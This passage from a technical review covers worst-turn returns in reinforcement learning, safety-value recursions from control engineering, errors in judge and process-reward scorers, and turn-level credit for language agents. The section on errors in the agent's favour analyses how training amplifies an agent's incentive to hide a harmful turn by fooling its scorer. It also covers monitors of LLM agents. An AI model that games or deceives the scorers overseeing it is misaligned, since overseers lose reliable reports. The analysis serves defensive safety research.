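Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The first test of the recursion used a grid of 3 by 12 cells with gold mines, where the agent has 11 moves. The bottom row yields the highest total, 27.5. The top row yields 26.8 but contains the richest mine, worth 9. In all ten runs of each method, ordinary Q-learning settled on the bottom row and the maximum version on the top row. In molecule design, the new recursion raised the best predicted activity against one HIV target from 9.05 to 9.20, with similarly small gains on two others. Performance was sensitive to the discount factor, and the best setting differed between rewards.

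Gottipati and colleagues also proved that the recursion is a *contraction*, meaning that each round of updates shrinks the largest error by at least the factor $\gamma$. The estimates therefore converge to a single set of values, but these are not necessarily the expected maxima. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that a non-linear Bellman equation defines its own values. The 2020 derivation also moves an expectation inside the maximum, which is exact only without randomness.

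Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024) show the problem with a short counterexample in *To the Max*. The first action gives a reward of 6. One policy then receives 12 or 0, and another receives 9 or 7, each with equal probability. The expected maxima are 9 and 8, so the first policy is better, but the recursion values them at 6 and 8 and ranks the second higher. Veviurko and colleagues credit Cui and Yu (2023) with the proof that replacing the sum with a maximum works only in deterministic settings. The moves in the gold-mining grid are deterministic, so the counterexample doesn't undermine that result. It does apply to language agents, which sample their actions and can't predict the replies.

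### Carrying the running minimum in the state

The learner can optimise the minimum correctly if its state includes the lowest score so far. Veviurko and colleagues do this for the maximum by adding the best reward so far to the inputs of the value function. Nägele and colleagues cover a much wider class of aggregations and leave the learning algorithm unchanged. For a minimum, the state becomes the pair $(s_t, m_{t-1})$, where $m_{t-1}$ is the lowest score before turn $t$. The reward for the first turn is its score, and the reward for each later turn is the change in the running minimum that the previous section introduced.

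| Turn | Score | Lowest score before | Reward paid | Lowest score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | none | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The rewards add up to 0.2, which is the minimum of the five scores. Because the return is now a sum, the ordinary Bellman equation holds even when outcomes are random. In the opening example, the learner has already collected 0.5, and the next change is equally likely to be −0.5 or 0. The expected change is therefore −0.25, which gives the correct total of 0.25. Nägele and colleagues prove that the expected sum equals the expected minimum for every policy, so the convergence results for Q-learning and the policy gradient carry over. The equality requires $\gamma = 1$, because discounted changes would not add up to the minimum.

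The extra number also lets the agent choose better actions. In the two-turn gamble from the previous section, the right second action depends on the first score. A learner that keeps the first score in its state achieves an expected minimum of −0.15. Nägele and colleagues found that Cui and Yu's recursion, which omits that score, always takes the cautious action and achieves −0.5.

Other aggregations need different amounts of memory. The product needs one number, the average needs the running total and the number of turns, and the blended return needs those two and the running minimum. The lower quantile needs a list of the lowest scores, which grows with the maximum length. With a share of 5% and up to 100 turns, the learner has to keep the five lowest. Tang and colleagues derive similar recursions from a general algebraic account of how rewards accumulate. Cheng and colleagues instead reweight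 the step scores so that a standard sum behaves like a minimum.

#### What the experiments found

One experiment by Nägele and colleagues resembles combining a completion reward with a worst-turn score. An agent lands a simulated spacecraft in gusting wind and maximises its usual rewards minus a constant times its highest speed during the flight. They compared it with an agent penalised for its squared speed at every step. Across a range of penalty sizes, with five training runs for each, penalising only the highest speed consistently gave a better trade-off between task reward and top speed.

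The other experiments use a maximum or a ratio. In one, an agent simplifies diagrams of quantum processes over 20 steps. It reached the best performance in about half as many training steps when it was rewarded for the best diagram it found instead of the total improvement by the end. In a search for quantum programs, Nägele and colleagues averaged each agent's performance over all of training. Agents trained to optimise the maximum scored between 3% and 62% higher on five tasks of preparing quantum states, but almost the same on five tasks of finding error-correcting codes.

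They also trained an investment agent directly on the Sharpe ratio, the average gain divided by its standard deviation. Its ratio was 13.33 in the training years, against 10.51 for an agent trained on the usual approximation. In the test years the ratios were 0.51 and 0.53. The construction made the chosen objective easier to optimise, but the agent had overfitted to the training years.

The agent learned slowly at first when trajectories were many hundreds of steps long. Nägele and colleagues suspect this was because it received a reward of zero for almost the whole trajectory, and they suggest starting with short trajectories and lengthening them. An agent trained on a minimum would have the same problem after one very bad early turn.

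### Scoring only the turns ahead

Researchers who train agents to route data through networks ran into the same lack of feedback after an early low score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Routing for Heterogeneous Multi-Hop Wireless Networks* (2025) considers an agent that builds a route one link at a time and is rewarded by the speed of the slowest link. If an early link is slow, it determines the reward, so later choices appear irrelevant and the agent doesn't learn.

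*Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Routing and Spectrum Access in Physical Layer* (2020) addresses this by crediting each choice, once the route is complete, with the value of the weakest link from that point onwards. For the five turns in the table, this gives 0.2 to each of the first four turns and 0.7 to the last.

Learning from completed trajectories in this way is a *Monte Carlo* method, and it avoids the problem with expectations. In the opening example, half of the observed minima are 0 and half are 0.5, so their average is the correct 0.25. However, the estimates are noisier, and the learner has to wait until a trajectory ends. If the learner reuses stored trajectories, its estimates also describe a slightly older version of the policy.

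Scoring only the turns ahead is a slightly different objective from the worst-turn return. In the two-turn gamble, an agent that ignores its first score always gambles and gets an expected minimum of −0.2 instead of −0.15. This difference can be an advantage for safety, because an agent that has already scored 0.2 still loses credit if it later scores 0.4.

### Safety values in control engineering

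Engineers who design controllers for robots and vehicles also maximise a minimum over time. Their method, *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, takes its name from the type of differential equation that it solves in continuous time. It starts from a *safety margin* $g(s)$, which is positive in safe states and negative in failed ones. The distance to the nearest obstacle is a typical choice. The *safety value* of a state is the closest approach to failure under the best available policy:

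$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0}\, g(s_t)$$

If $V(s)$ is at least 0, some policy can avoid failure forever, and these states form the *safe set*. If $V(s)$ is negative, failure is unavoidable, even if the current margin is positive. A car that is 20 metres from a wall and needs 30 metres to stop has a margin of 20 and a negative safety value.

For a system without randomness, *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) states the recursion as

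$$V(s) = \min\big\{g(s),\; \max_a V(s')\big\}$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. Controllers often face unpredictable disturbances such as wind. Engineers commonly assume the worst disturbance instead of averaging over all of them. A minimum over disturbances combines with a minimum over time without error, so the problem with expectations doesn't arise.

Solving this recursion exactly on a grid soon becomes impractical, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Learning it from experience can fail because the recursion can have more than one solution. For example, if a robot stands still forever in a state with a margin of 1, the recursion becomes $V = \min(1, V)$, which any number up to 1 satisfies. A learner that starts with an estimate of −5 will never change it. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*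 (2024) explains that temporal-difference learning needs a contraction to guarantee convergence to one solution.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, made the recursion a contraction by adding a discount:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma \min\big\{g(s),\; \max_a V(s')\big\}$$

The formula is equivalent to assuming that the episode ends at the current state with probability $1-\gamma$, in which case only the current margin counts, and continues with probability $\gamma$. For the robot standing still, the only solution is now $V = 1$. Fisac and colleagues checked their learned values against analytic and numerical solutions, then learned safe sets and controllers for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

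### What discounting does to the guarantee

Consider a path on which failure is certain. The margins are 4, 3, 2, 1 and then −1, where the system stays. The true safety value is −1 at every point. With $\gamma = 0.9$, we can compute the discounted values backwards from the end:

| Margin | Calculation | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | failed state | −1 |
| 1 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) | −0.80 |
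| 2 | 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−0.80) | −0.52 |
| 3 | 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (−0.52) | −0.17 |
| 4 | 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × (−0.17) | +0.25 |

The first state gets a positive value, so the method classifies it as safe although failure follows four steps later. If the margin stays at 1 until it drops to −1 when the system fails after $n$ steps, the discounted value is $1 - 2\gamma^n$. This is positive when failure is at least 7 steps away at $\gamma = 0.9$, 69 steps away at 0.99 and 693 steps away at 0.999. In a deterministic system the discounted value is never below the true one, so discounting can make a state that leads to failure look safe, but it can't make a safe state look unsafe.

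The exact guarantee returns only as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and that is also where the contraction disappears. In practice, researchers raise $\gamma$ gradually during training. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, avoid the trade-off by multiplying future margins by a shrinking positive factor, which can't change their sign. In step-by-step form, this amounts to

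$$V(s) = \min\big\{g(s),\; \gamma \max_a V(s')\big\}$$

On the path above, the first state now has a value of −0.66, so it counts as unsafe. The recursion is a contraction for any $\gamma$ below 1. However, the value no longer measures the margin well, because over an endless horizon the discounted margins of a safe path shrink to zero, whether the path passes 1 metre from the obstacle or 100. *Infinite Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2022) had earlier introduced a contracting recursion that recovers the exact set of states from which a controller can reach a target without failing on the way.

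Learning with a correct recursion can still be too slow to be useful. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained safety values for a humanoid robot that had to keep its balance and avoid obstacles. The one-step recursion of Fisac and colleagues passes information about a fall back by only one step per update. Chen, Li and colleagues instead take the worst signal over a random number of steps, 100 on average in the main setting, and then rely on the current estimate for later steps.

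The warning score measures how early the warning came, as a share of the time between the start of an episode and the failure. On flat ground in simulation, the one-step method scored 22% and the multi-step method 99.98%. The one-step method also classified 49% of doomed states as safe, compared with 0.2% for the multi-step method. Removing the discount from the one-step method raised its warning score only to 26%, so slow propagation explains most of the gap. All methods had 2,000 training steps, and the one-step method might catch up with more. The multi-step method's lead was smaller on the physical robot. For balance, it scored 81% against the one-step method's 62%. For collisions, it scored 74% against 14%, compared with 99% against 23% in simulation.

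Chen and colleagues also fitted a value directly to the worst signal in the rest of each trajectory. This Monte Carlo baseline scored above 99% on all three simulated tasks. Chen and colleagues consider it impractical for robots in general, because a robot's operation rarely divides into complete episodes with known outcomes.

### Learning safety and task reward together

A safety value alone doesn't tell an agent how to do its job. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two in one recursion. Leaving out the disturbance that their version also includes, it is

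$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\min\{r, g\} + \gamma \min\big\{\,r + \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big],\; Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)\big\}$$

The first term inside the second minimum is the ordinary task value. The other, $Q_{\text{safe}}$, is the discounted safety value of the agent's current policy. The algorithm learns this safety value at the same time but with faster updates. While the safety value is higher, the agent gains by earning more task reward. Once the task value reaches it, the agent can improve only by becoming safer.

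For problems small enough to store every value in a table, Rao and colleagues prove that the learner converges to the highest task return a policy can earn without ever leaving the safe set. The proof requires multiplying the safety margin by a large constant so that the cap doesn't interfere with the task in safe states. With rewards up to 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, a sufficient constant is 101 divided by the smallest safety value of any safe policy. If that value is 0.1, the constant is 1,010.

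The safety part of the recursion takes the minimum of the current margin and an *expected* later value. When outcomes are random, that expected value can be good despite a small chance of disaster, which is how the gamble in the opening example was overrated. The proof rules this out by assuming that the learned safety value is clearly negative for every action that has any chance of leaving the safe set under some disturbance.

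Their experiments cover 11 simulated control tasks, such as hopping and walking, in which an adversary disturbs the agent. They trained each method five times and evaluated every trained agent on 300 runs. For five of the tasks, the table gives average reward and, after the slash, average safety cost.

| Task | Joint value | Safety filter | SAC-Lag | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 / 0.03 | 1,170 / 0.00 | 755 / 0.40 | 1,074 / 0.97 |
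| Walker | 2,870 / 0.00 | 973 / 0.00 | 701 / 0.27 | 3,963 / 0.25 |
| Ant, velocity task | 941 / 0.00 | 674 / 0.05 | 1,252 / 0.12 | 113 / 0.89 |
| Half-cheetah, velocity task | 1,783 / 0.00 | 986 / 0.01 | 2,256 / 0.15 | 2,214 / 152.87 |
| Walker, velocity task | 1,842 / 0.01 | 547 / 0.35 | 462 / 0.76 | 1,583 / 1.56 |

The safety filter lets an ordinary task policy act until danger is close and then overrides it. SAC-Lag and PPO-Lag instead limit the expected total cost. The joint method's average cost was at most 0.03 on all 11 tasks. It rounded to zero on seven, and so did the filter's. The joint method's clearest advantage over the filter is task reward, which was higher on ten of the 11. On three of the tasks in the table, a method with a cost limit earned considerably more reward but violated the constraint more often.

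These agents use neural networks, which the proof for tables doesn't cover, so Rao and colleagues have to tune the constant by hand. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) addresses the same problem by treating the learned policy as untrusted and using a separate supervisory controller to check what it proposes. The guarantee depends on that controller.

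### What carries over to language agents

Language agents are in some ways easier to train on a minimum than robots. Their tasks usually end, often at a fixed turn limit, so a learner can work backwards from the last turn. No later value is missing there, so the learner doesn't need a discount to get a unique solution. Complete trajectories also provide Monte Carlo targets. A developer can fit a value function to the worst score in the remaining turns, and its estimates stay correct on average when outcomes are random. Chen and colleagues use this method as a baseline but consider it impractical for robots.

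The running minimum can also be used with language agents, although the history an agent reads normally doesn't include its turn scores. During training, the developer can give the lowest score so far to the value function. After deployment, the agent has to infer that score from the text unless a scorer runs alongside it.

Two projects have applied safety values directly to language models. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) treat text generation as a system that moves through the model's internal states. They learn a safety value over those states, which forecasts unsafe text several tokens ahead and can be used to steer the model away from it. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) trains a monitor for language-model agents together with a policy that takes over when failure is close. In a driving task, a monitor based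 on the safety classifier LlamaGuard didn't reliably recognise danger while recovery was still possible, but the jointly trained monitor intervened early enough for the recovery policy to act. A monitor trained with a 1-billion-parameter model also protected larger agents.

The main difference from obstacle avoidance is that agent turns have no measured distance to failure. A learner can measure how close it is to an obstacle, so near misses show it where the danger lies before anything goes wrong. Turn scores usually come from a judge and can drop without warning. For example, an agent may list the files in a folder, write a deletion command and run it, with scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0. A value function can still learn to give a lower value at the first of these turns, but only from trajectories that ended in a deletion, or from a judge that marks down preparatory steps.

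In control, a margin of zero also marks the boundary between safe and failed states. A judge's score between 0 and 1 has no such boundary, so the developer has to choose a threshold, and moving it from 0.3 to 0.5 changes which states count as safe. Even a perfect solution would guarantee only that the judge's scores stay above that threshold. The worst-case treatment of disturbances is also harder to transfer, because a user or a web page can send an agent almost any text. Rao and colleagues list well-defined continuous margins and full knowledge of the state among their method's requirements, and language agents commonly lack both.

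Some harms an agent can cause do have a measurable margin. A developer can measure how much of a spending limit remains, or how many more customer records the agent may export under a cap. The recursions apply to these quantities almost as they do to a robot, with the remaining allowance in place of the distance to the wall.

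## Score errors, noisy gradients and credit for single turns

In the derivations so far, we mostly assumed that every turn score is correct, but judges and process reward models make mistakes. The method of aggregating scores determines how much those mistakes distort the return and affects how much an agent can learn from each turn.

### Random errors make the minimum pessimistic

Suppose every turn of a trajectory deserves the same score $r$, and the scorer adds an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The average of the observed scores is correct in expectation, and its standard deviation is $s/\sqrt{n}$, so it becomes more accurate as the trajectory gets longer. The minimum instead picks the turn with the most unfavourable error. Its expected value is

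$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_t x_t\big] = r - b_n s, \qquad b_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

where $x_t$ are the observed scores, and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The integral is a special case of the formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) for the expected value of a draw of any rank.

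| Number of turns | Expected minimum, below the truth | Standard deviation of the minimum | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00s | 1.00s |
| 10 | 1.54s | 0.59s | 0.32s |
| 50 | 2.25s | 0.46s | 0.14s |
| 100 | 2.51s | 0.43s | 0.10s |

With $s = 0.1$, an agent that deserves 0.9 on each of 100 turns has an expected worst-turn return of about 0.65, while a one-turn refusal that deserves 0.8 has an expected return of 0.8. Scoring by the worst turn therefore ranks the refusal above the long attempt, even though every turn of the long attempt is better than the refusal. This happens for any $s$ above about 0.04. In a GRPO group, subtracting the mean cancels this downward bias only between attempts of equal length, so training still favours short attempts over long ones.

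The errors also make it harder to tell good trajectories from bad ones. If one of the 100 turns deserves 0.5 and the others 0.9, the expected minimum is still about 0.50, because the bad turn usually remains the lowest. The true minimums of this trajectory and the flawless one differ by 0.40, but the observed minimums differ by only about 0.15.

Normally distributed errors are a fairly mild case. Suppose a judge correctly gives 0.9 to good turns but mistakenly gives 0 to one in 100. The standard deviation of its scores is about 0.09, close to the value above. Over 100 good turns, the expected average falls only to 0.891, but the expected minimum falls to 0.33, because only 37% of trajectories have no mistaken 0.

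### False alarms accumulate with length

The same calculation applies to a scorer that marks each turn as safe or unsafe. If it wrongly flags 1% of safe turns, independently, it flags a trajectory of $n$ safe turns with probability $1 - 0.99^n$. That is about 10% for ten turns and 63% for 100. To flag only 5% of 100-turn trajectories in which every turn is safe, the scorer would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.05% of safe turns.

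A flag also becomes less informative as trajectories get longer. Suppose 5% of trajectories contain one unsafe turn and the scorer catches 90% of unsafe turns. A third of flagged ten-turn trajectories are then unsafe, compared with only 7% of flagged 100-turn trajectories. At 100 turns, most penalties for unsafe behaviour therefore fall on trajectories with no unsafe turn.

Current step scorers make far more mistakes than this. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) lists how often five models accept correct reasoning steps and catch wrong ones on a benchmark for step scorers. The last column extends the paper's figures to ten correct steps, assuming independent errors.

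| Scorer | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Chance of a false alarm in ten correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% | 38% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 37% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% | 84% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% | over 99% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 85% |

The two scorers with the fewest false alarms also miss the most wrong steps. Agrawal and colleagues trace the misses partly to the training data. In PRM800K, a widely used set of step labels, 73.1% of the steps but only 14.2% of the solutions are correct. A scorer trained on it learns to accept plausible steps.

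### When errors are correlated

Errors within one trajectory are rarely independent. A judge biased against an agent's writing style may mark down all of its turns. If any two errors in a trajectory have correlation $c$, the expected minimum is $b_n s\sqrt{1-c}$ below the true score, and the standard deviation of the average is $s\sqrt{c + (1-c)/n}$. With $c = 0.5$ and 100 turns, the minimum's shortfall drops from 2.51s to 1.77s, while the average's standard deviation rises from 0.10s to 0.71s. Correlation removes much of the average's advantage. In the extreme case, where a false alarm hits either every turn of a trajectory or none, a 1% false-alarm rate flags only 1% of blameless trajectories.

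Automatic labelling may be one source of such correlation. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes labels based on whether the model later succeeds. A correct step gets a low label if the model goes wrong afterwards, and a wrong step gets a high label if the model later corrects itself. One late mistake can therefore lower the labels of many earlier steps, and a scorer trained on these labels may learn the same pattern.

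### Corrections and their costs

No correction removes the bias in every case. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (Van Hasselt, 2013) studies the opposite problem, estimating the highest of several true means from noisy samples. The highest sample mean is too high on average, and no estimator is unbiased for all sets of normal distributions, because a reasonable estimator changes smoothly with the data, while the true maximum has a kink wherever a different item becomes the highest. The same argument applies to a minimum.

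The simplest *calibration* adds the expected shortfall $b_n s$ back to the observed minimum. This is right when all turns deserve the same score, but it adds too much when one turn is clearly the worst, because that turn's observed score is already roughly unbiased. With $s = 0.1$, a 100-turn trajectory whose worst turn deserves 0.05 would get about 0.30. The correction also grows with length, so an agent with one terrible turn could raise its score by about 0.1 by padding a ten-turn trajectory to 100 turns. Comparing only attempts of similar length avoids both problems.

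A developer can instead set a stricter alarm threshold for longer trajectories, but the scorer then misses more unsafe turns. Suppose unsafe turns score three standard deviations below safe ones on average. A threshold with a 1% false alarm rate catches 75% of unsafe turns. Lowering the rate to 0.05%, as 100-turn trajectories require, reduces the share caught to 39%.

Some methods adjust each score for its uncertainty. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) trains a scorer to predict how reliable each score is, and subtracts half the estimated standard deviation from the score. This makes the scorer less likely to accept a doubtful step. But when a trajectory is scored by its worst turn, the subtraction makes the result even more pessimistic, because an unfamiliar but harmless turn can get the lowest score.

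*Rechecking* scores the lowest turn again and uses only the new score. If all turns deserve the same score, this removes the bias. Otherwise the new score is too high on average, because the turn that scored lowest may not be the worst. Suppose one of ten turns deserves 0.7, the others deserve 0.9, and $s = 0.1$. The bad turn scores lowest only about two-thirds of the time, so the rechecked score averages 0.765. The uncorrected minimum averages 0.675, which is closer to the true 0.7. Van Hasselt proved that rechecking can introduce a larger error than the one it removes.

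Rechecking works better for flags. If a second, independent judgement has to confirm every flag, the false alarm rate per turn drops from 1% to 0.01%, and the scorer flags about 1% of blameless 100-turn trajectories instead of 63%. This requires about one extra judgement per blameless trajectory and lowers the catch rate for harm from 90% to 81%. But if the second judge repeats half of the first one's false alarms, 39% of blameless trajectories still get a flag. Asking the same model twice may therefore help much less than asking two different models.

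A soft minimum reduces the pessimism by giving every turn some weight. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Weighted Q-Learning* (2020) describes a related estimator of a maximum, which weights each item by its probability of being the highest. Its bias lies between that of the plain maximum and that of rechecking. For the weighted-average soft minimum with normal errors and equal true scores, the shortfall levels off near $s^2/T$ as trajectories get longer. If $s$ and $T$ are both 0.1, this limit is 0.1, compared with a shortfall of 0.25 for the minimum at 100 turns. But at this temperature, the good turns in a long trajectory can outweigh a bad one, as derived earlier.

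### Errors in the agent's favour

Training also leads the agent to turns that the scorer wrongly approves. When the return is the minimum turn score, an agent can gain from a harmful turn only if the scorer misses it, because a correct low score would set the return. With an average over 100 turns, the agent may gain even if the scorer catches the harmful turn, because slightly better scores on other turns can make up for it.

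The minimum therefore gives an agent a much stronger incentive both to avoid a harmful turn and to hide one. If the other 99 turns score 0.9, fooling the scorer into giving the harmful turn 0.9 instead of 0 raises the minimum by 0.9 and the average by 0.009. Agrawal and colleagues use a standard result to show how training amplifies such errors. When training penalises departures from the original model with strength $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the original probability of an output by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward. If we apply this to whole trajectories with $\beta = 0.1$, a scorer that misses the harmful turn makes the trajectory about 8,100 times more likely under the minimum, but only 1.09 times more likely under the average. A scorer used with a minimum therefore needs testing against agents trained to fool it. A scorer that overrates every turn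 equally raises the minimum and the average by the same amount.

Misses and false alarms also have different effects when a developer keeps only unflagged trajectories. Suppose half of all trajectories are safe, the other half contain one unsafe turn, and the scorer misses 69% of unsafe turns, as Qwen-PRM-7B does with wrong reasoning steps. Only 59% of the unflagged trajectories are then safe, and generating more trajectories doesn't change that share. If all trajectories are equally long, false alarms remove safe and unsafe ones in almost the same proportion, so they mainly waste samples. With a false alarm rate of 1% per turn over 100 turns, the developer needs to generate about 2.7 times as many trajectories to keep the same number. Agrawal and colleagues prove the corresponding result for selecting the best of many answers.

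Repeated harm is easier to catch. If each unsafe trajectory contains five unsafe turns and the scorer misses them independently, it misses all five only 16% of the time, and 86% of unflagged trajectories are safe. The improvement disappears if the scorer misses all five for the same reason.

### One advantage per trajectory or one per turn

Once a trajectory has a return, the algorithm still has to assign credit or blame to individual turns. GRPO spreads the penalty for one bad turn over the whole trajectory. Cheng and colleagues' soft minimum puts the whole penalty on the worst turn as its temperature approaches zero. This does not penalize the good turns, but it gives them no direct signal, much as training on CVaR learns from only a few trajectories. It also relies heavily on the scorer's accuracy, since a false alarm puts the whole penalty on one harmless action.

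Wei and colleagues compared the two kinds of credit on a two-turn task where the agent searches Wikipedia and then answers a question. One version of GRPO added the search and answer rewards and gave both turns the same advantage. Another gave each turn its own advantage, which combined that turn's reward with later ones. Answers exactly matched the reference 33% of the time with the shared advantage and 50% of the time with separate ones.

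Their method needs several alternative actions from the same history at every turn, so the number of trajectories grows exponentially with length. With eight alternatives per turn, a ten-turn task would require $8^9$, or about 134 million, trajectories. Longer tasks usually need a learned value function, or *critic*, as the baseline for each turn's advantage. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* offers some evidence that turns are a sensible unit for estimating value with a critic. Across 2,048 trajectories from one search agent, differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variation in the critic's values within a trajectory.

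*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) avoids training a critic. It measures how probable the correct answer is under a frozen language model before and after each tool call, and credits the call with the change. A search that finds useful evidence can receive positive credit even if the agent later answers wrongly. In the basic version, the changes add up to the difference between the last and first values, so redundant calls can't raise the total. The method requires a known correct answer, which a safety rule such as "leak no passwords" doesn't provide.

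### Decision density

*Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) derives how much turn-level credit can help. It calls a turn *routine* if every action available to the agent leads to the same distribution of returns, and *critical* otherwise. For a coding agent, choosing which file to patch is usually critical. Choosing whether to run one test or the full suite may be routine once the agent has decided to look at the test failures. The *decision density* $\delta$ is the expected number of critical turns divided by the total number of turns.

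Let $u_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ be the direction that makes the action at turn $t$ more likely. The two gradient estimates are

$$g_{\text{traj}} = A\sum_{t=1}^{n} u_t, \qquad g_{\text{turn}} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} A_t u_t$$

where $A$ is the shared advantage and $A_t$ is the advantage of turn $t$ alone. At a routine turn the action has no effect on the return, so the expected value of $A$ is the same number $k$ for every action. The expected contribution of that turn to the trajectory-level estimate is

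$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h_t)\; k = k\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h_t) = k\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Routine turns therefore don't bias either estimate, and the whole expected signal comes from the critical turns.

The difference lies in the noise. With a perfect critic, $A_t$ is exactly 0 at every routine turn, so adding such turns leaves the turn-level estimate unchanged. In the trajectory-level estimate, each routine turn adds a random push that cancels only over many trajectories. If the number of critical turns stays fixed while routine turns are added, the variance of this estimate grows in proportion to $n$ and its standard deviation in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. Since $n$ is then proportional to $1/\delta$, the signal-to-noise ratios satisfy

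$$\frac{\text{SNR}_{\text{turn}}}{\text{SNR}_{\text{traj}}} \;\propto\; \delta^{-1/2}$$

Reducing the density, the share of turns that matter, from 1 to 0.01 multiplies the advantage of turn-level credit by ten. A long task in which every turn matters shows no such increase, so the advantage depends on the share of routine turns and not on length itself.

The derivation assumes that the agent still varies its actions on routine turns and that the returns in a group differ. If the agent always takes the same action on a routine turn, that turn adds no noise. Real tasks also contain turns that are only approximately routine. Pernot and Retault therefore treat the formula as an upper limit on how fast the benefit can grow.

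#### The Diluted Doors experiment

Pernot and Retault tested the formula in *Diluted Doors*, an artificial environment where the experimenter can set the density exactly. The agent makes four critical choices, each among four doors of which one is correct, and its final reward is the share of these choices it gets right. Each critical choice comes with $L$ routine choices among four paths that lead to identical situations, so the density is $1/(1+L)$. They varied $L$ from 0 to 50, which gives trajectories of 4 to 204 turns, and used a small transformer with 30,000 parameters as the policy.

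Before training, they compared the two gradient estimates using exact values in place of a learned critic. The turn-level estimate had 2.30 times the signal-to-noise ratio of the other at a density of 1, and 17.41 times at 1/51. A power law in density fitted these ratios with an exponent of −0.508, close to the predicted −0.5 ($R^2 = 0.999$).

The benefit in training was smaller. At a density of 1, both methods needed about 77 training steps to reach an average reward of 0.9. At 1/51, the trajectory-level method needed about 225 steps and the turn-level method about 102. The speed-up grew as density fell, but with an exponent of only −0.19. It also leaves out the computation used to estimate the values, which took eight fresh attempts from every state the turn-level method visited.

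A less accurate critic brings the noise back, because its errors give routine turns advantages other than 0. If $\sigma^2$ measures the variance per turn that these errors add to the gradient, the relative gain becomes proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\delta + \sigma^2}}$$

Once $\sigma^2$ is much larger than the density, making critical turns rarer no longer increases the benefit. The formula also assumes that the critic's errors average out. A systematically wrong critic can push training in the wrong direction, and a signal-to-noise ratio doesn't measure that.

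#### What this suggests for the worst-turn return

Pernot and Retault study only rewards that arrive at the end of a trajectory, and they ran no experiments with language-model agents, so applying their result to the minimum turn score is an inference. The mathematical step is small, because a developer can calculate the minimum when the trajectory ends and give it as a final reward, and the argument about routine turns still holds.

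The scoring rule affects which turns are critical. If the return is the average turn score, any turn whose action affects its own score also affects the return, so the decision density may be close to 1. If the return is the lowest turn score, a turn is critical only if an action there could change that minimum, directly or through later turns. Once a turn has scored 0.05, for example, later turns are routine unless they could score even lower. The same task can therefore have a much lower decision density under the minimum, and giving every turn the same advantage would add more noise.

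If only four turns in 100 can affect the minimum, the decision density is 0.04, and the advantage of turn-level credit could be up to five times as large as at a density of 1. A critic error of $\sigma^2 = 0.04$ would reduce that factor to about 3.5. No one has measured the decision density of real agents under either aggregation, so these figures only illustrate the formula.

### When concentrating credit fails

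Turn-level credit helps only if it reaches the turns that matter. In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on simulated retail customer service, where a program checks the final state of a database. In each repetition, they trained every version on the same batch of trajectories, so the versions differed only in how they credited the turns. One version gave the same advantage to every turn, and another concentrated it on the turns that brought the database closer to the correct state.

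The untrained model scored 0.522 on a measure of how many required database changes the agent got right. Training with the advantage spread over every turn raised the score to 0.563, while concentrating the advantage on the turns with visible progress lowered it to 0.510. Concentrating the advantage on random turns instead gave about the same result. In 98% of trajectories, the progress appeared in a single turn, the final change to the database. But a successful agent first had to look up the customer, the order and the product, and those turns received no credit.

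A second experiment kept the total credit equal and varied how many turns shared it. Putting all the credit on one turn lowered the success rate by 4.8 percentage points compared with spreading it over all turns, and putting it on about three turns lowered the rate by 1.7 points. Sharing the credit among all tool calls made no clear difference. In a small artificial task, concentrating the credit was better only when the checker could detect about 80% of the necessary turns. These results cover a single update of the model, so they don't show what happens over a full training run.

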